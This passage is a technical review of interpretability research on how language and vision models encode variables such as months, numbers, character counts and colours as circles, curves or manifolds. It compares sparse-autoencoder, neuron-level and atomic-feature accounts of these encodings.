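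They also reanalysed how seven language models represent stars and other celestial objects. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts blocks of three, five and seven coordinates. The first block places the objects on an ordinary sphere, and the other two are higher-frequency waves over that sphere. Five of the seven models had this structure. On this account, a model can use 15 dimensions to represent a star's position in the sky, which two numbers are enough to specify.

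### The same number code in different models

The best evidence on whether different models share an encoding comes from numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 vary along the number line. The embeddings had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, including older word embeddings and language models that aren't transformers.

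The finding is less impressive than it sounds, because a list of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same periods. The list peaks at multiples of ten, presumably because people write round numbers more often. But these counts can't be used to tell a last digit of 3 from a last digit of 7 unless numbers ending in 3 and 7 consistently differ in how often they occur.

Fu and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, in which a linear classifier must find a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. They trained several models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, and scored the classifiers so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 96 for odd versus even and 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, stayed at chance, although its wave with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. A wave requires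 only that the average embeddings for different remainders differ. If the embeddings within each group vary widely enough in the directions in which the averages differ, no classifier can separate the groups.

The researchers also changed the training text. When they replaced every number with a random draw from the overall frequencies, the waves remained but the classifiers' accuracy fell to chance. Limiting how many numbers a passage contains also made the classifiers less accurate. A usable number code therefore seems to depend on which words and numbers occur together, as one would expect from the symmetry theory.

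Almost all the published language models tested, which ranged from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, passed the stricter test. This is strong evidence that periodic number codes are common across models, but showing that each model calculates with them would require interventions like those on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Searching without a list

We can use the theory to decide where to look for such encodings, but not to estimate how much of a model's activity they account for. Engels and colleagues have done the most systematic search so far. They used their indices to rank 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, and the clusters for weekdays, months and years were among the top 30. Few of the other high-scoring clusters had a clear meaning.

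They give four possible reasons:

- They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters.
- Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions.
- The clustering may be too weak to find some of them.
- There may not be many.

Later results make the second reason more plausible. The search scored only two-dimensional slices of each cluster, using principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5. A curve that winds through six dimensions may not stand out in any of these slices. The search also averaged the scores across slices, which lowers the score of a simple circle because it fills just one slice. The clustering is also a limitation because it can't join latents that point in very different directions.

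The ranking of the clusters also depends on how one combines the indices. When Engels and colleagues combined them another way, weekdays and years stayed near the top, but months fell from 28th to 105th, so someone who read only the top 50 clusters would have missed them. The count of three known circles among 1,000 clusters is therefore a poor estimate of how common such encodings are.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude more confidently that manifolds are "ubiquitous" in language models, after finding a curve or surface for every variable they plotted in Llama 3.1 8B. Colours, for example, lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. When they moved activations between the average activations for different values, the model's descriptions of temperatures and colours changed smoothly.

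But they chose concepts that vary continuously and wrote prompts in which little else changed. This sample can show that such variables usually have curved encodings, but not what share of all variables are continuous. Their search without labels is better evidence on that point, because it found a manifold they had not chosen in advance, for imprecision in scientific text. However, they don't report how many of the groups it found had no such structure.

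The known cases differ a lot in how much evidence there is that a model uses them:

| Variable | Shape of the encoding | Evidence that a model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | Closed loops | Swaps and edits change answers to calendar questions |
| Whole numbers | Circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 | Swaps, steering and removing neurons change sums |
| Characters since the last line break | Winding curve in three to six dimensions | Swaps change where lines break |
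| Age, temperature and colour | Curves and surfaces | Steering changes the output smoothly |
| Years | Open, rippled curve | Edits along single directions change birth years |
| Positions of stars | Sphere with faster waves | None reported |

Most of these variables represent time, quantity or location. This may partly reflect which variables researchers have looked for, because it is much easier to write prompts for every month than for every degree of sarcasm.

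### How many dimensions does a concept have?

One can measure how many dimensions each concept uses by training a dictionary that allows several per concept, without choosing named variables to test. Fel and colleagues did this for the vision model DINOv3 with their block-sparse featurizers.

Their first measure is the number of bits needed to describe an activation $x$ to within a permitted error $\delta$:

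$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which $k$ of the $G$ groups are active. The other terms count the bits for the coordinates $z$ inside those groups, the remainder $r$ that the groups leave unexplained, and the dictionary $D$, whose bits are shared among $N$ tokens. The value of $\delta$ was chosen by degrading the activations until simple classifiers stopped working. Object recognition still worked with a fifth of the variance removed, but depth estimation tolerated the loss of only about a tenth.

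The best group size was two to four dimensions, and it fell as the number of groups grew. Larger groups may therefore help partly because there are too few groups to give each direction its own.

The second measure asks how much of its space a group really uses. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the group's coordinates over many inputs, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

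It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 2 for an evenly filled circle. In the worked example, the twelve months span 11 dimensions, but the value is only $9.05/1.98$, or about 4.6, because weak directions add little to it.

For DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when each group had 16 dimensions available. This is good evidence that groups don't just use every dimension they are given. But an already active group can use an extra dimension without penalty, so training somewhat favors capturing related variation. The measure also doesn't distinguish an irreducible surface from three independent variables that tend to be active together. And an average of 3 could come from many groups with one dimension and a few with eight.

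There is no comparable figure for a large language model. Fel and colleagues suggest that the value of 3 may reflect the spatial nature of vision, so the value for text may be different.

### Features that stay the same

The strongest evidence for one-dimensional features comes from Peng and colleagues, whose theory of atomic features holds that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, or atoms. They prove that a dictionary with $m$ latents should recover an atom if

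$$p_i \geq C\,T(m),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

This would explain why most latents in their medium-sized dictionaries for text embeddings had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text also shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

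They also found that a general latent lost to splitting can return in a larger dictionary. With 512 latents, one latent was active on nearly all the test words that begin with "a". With 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those words instead. With 131,072, a general latent for "a" reappeared alongside the specific ones. Dorrell's argument rules out this outcome under an L1 penalty, because a narrower category always makes the broader one redundant, but Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the general latent no longer disappeared. Too strict a limit on active latents therefore probably caused the splitting of nested categories.

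None of this rules out multidimensional encodings, because a piece of a manifold can be as stable as a complete feature. For example, crosscoders of different sizes for Claude 3.5 Haiku learned count latents with very similar ranges. The matching test is also easy to pass for circles, because it only requires a cosine of 0.7 between two directions. If a dictionary has at least four latents evenly spaced around a circle, every direction in the circle's plane is within 45 degrees of one of them and therefore counts as matched.

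Peng and colleagues argue that atoms can produce manifolds by themselves. They recorded the activations of twelve latents for months on all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", and those activations alone were enough to recover the loop of the year. If each date had activated only its own month's latent, at the same strength, the months would have been equally far apart and no loop would have appeared. The latents for nearby months must therefore overlap or vary in strength in a way that follows the calendar.

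Whether the two views conflict depends on the variable. The atomic theory needs any small set of atoms to be far from linearly dependent, which rules out three directions in the same plane. The twelve month vectors in the worked example look like a circle when plotted, but they don't actually lie in a plane. They all have length 1 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.33, so they are independent enough to serve as twelve separate atoms in a dictionary.

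Character counts are harder to reconcile with the theory. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents 150 counts almost entirely within six dimensions, where any seven directions are linearly dependent, so neither the 150 counts nor the ten latents that tile them can be atoms in this sense. The tests on text embeddings could not have detected this problem, because tracking the position in a line is of little use for summarising a whole text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

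### Readable neurons

Two publications from Goodfire in late 2026 argue that researchers should return to studying the model's own neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines the hidden units of the MLPs in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function, and given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

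Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. He calls the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range its "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

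If these results hold up, they weaken the case for SAEs more than the case for multidimensional encodings. MLP neurons read from the residual stream and write back to it, and an interpretable neuron can respond to one part of a curve. A neuron that is active only for March would count as having a single function, whether or not the months lie on a circle. Similarly, each of the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B has a simple description, such as a period and the remainders it responds to, but together they write a position on several circles.

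The symmetry theory doesn't depend on superposition either. In the simplest version of the theory, the months lie on a circle even if the embedding has as many dimensions as there are words.

There would be a real conflict if later layers read each neuron's output separately and never used the position that the neurons jointly encode. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an attention head compares the curves for line width and character count with a single dot product, which suggests that later layers do use the joint position. Average loss is also an insensitive test for such variables, because a model could get much worse at line breaks or date arithmetic while its loss on ordinary text barely changed.

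### Why there is no overall percentage

How common circles are in a layer depends on what is counted. In a hypothetical layer that encodes 1,000 variables along single directions and ten on circles, circles make up 1% of the variables and 2% of the dimensions. If an SAE uses one latent for each direction and 24 for each circle, circles make up 19% of the latents. If each single direction is active on 0.1% of tokens and each circle on 5%, circles make up a third of the variables active on an average token.

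The choice of cut-off adds further uncertainty. In the worked example, the months take up two dimensions if we count only the main circle, but ten if we want to capture 95% of the variance. The indices that Engels and colleagues used have no natural threshold either, and their values depend on the text as well as the model.

The total number of variables is also unknown. Anthropic's experience with Claude suggests that even a dictionary with millions of latents misses most of the rare ones. Many of these may be particular people, products or phrases, which a model could encode with little more than a single direction. Dates, numbers and positions in a text come up far more often. Multidimensional encodings are therefore probably a small share of all the variables in a language model but a much larger share of those it uses on a typical token, though nobody has measured either share.
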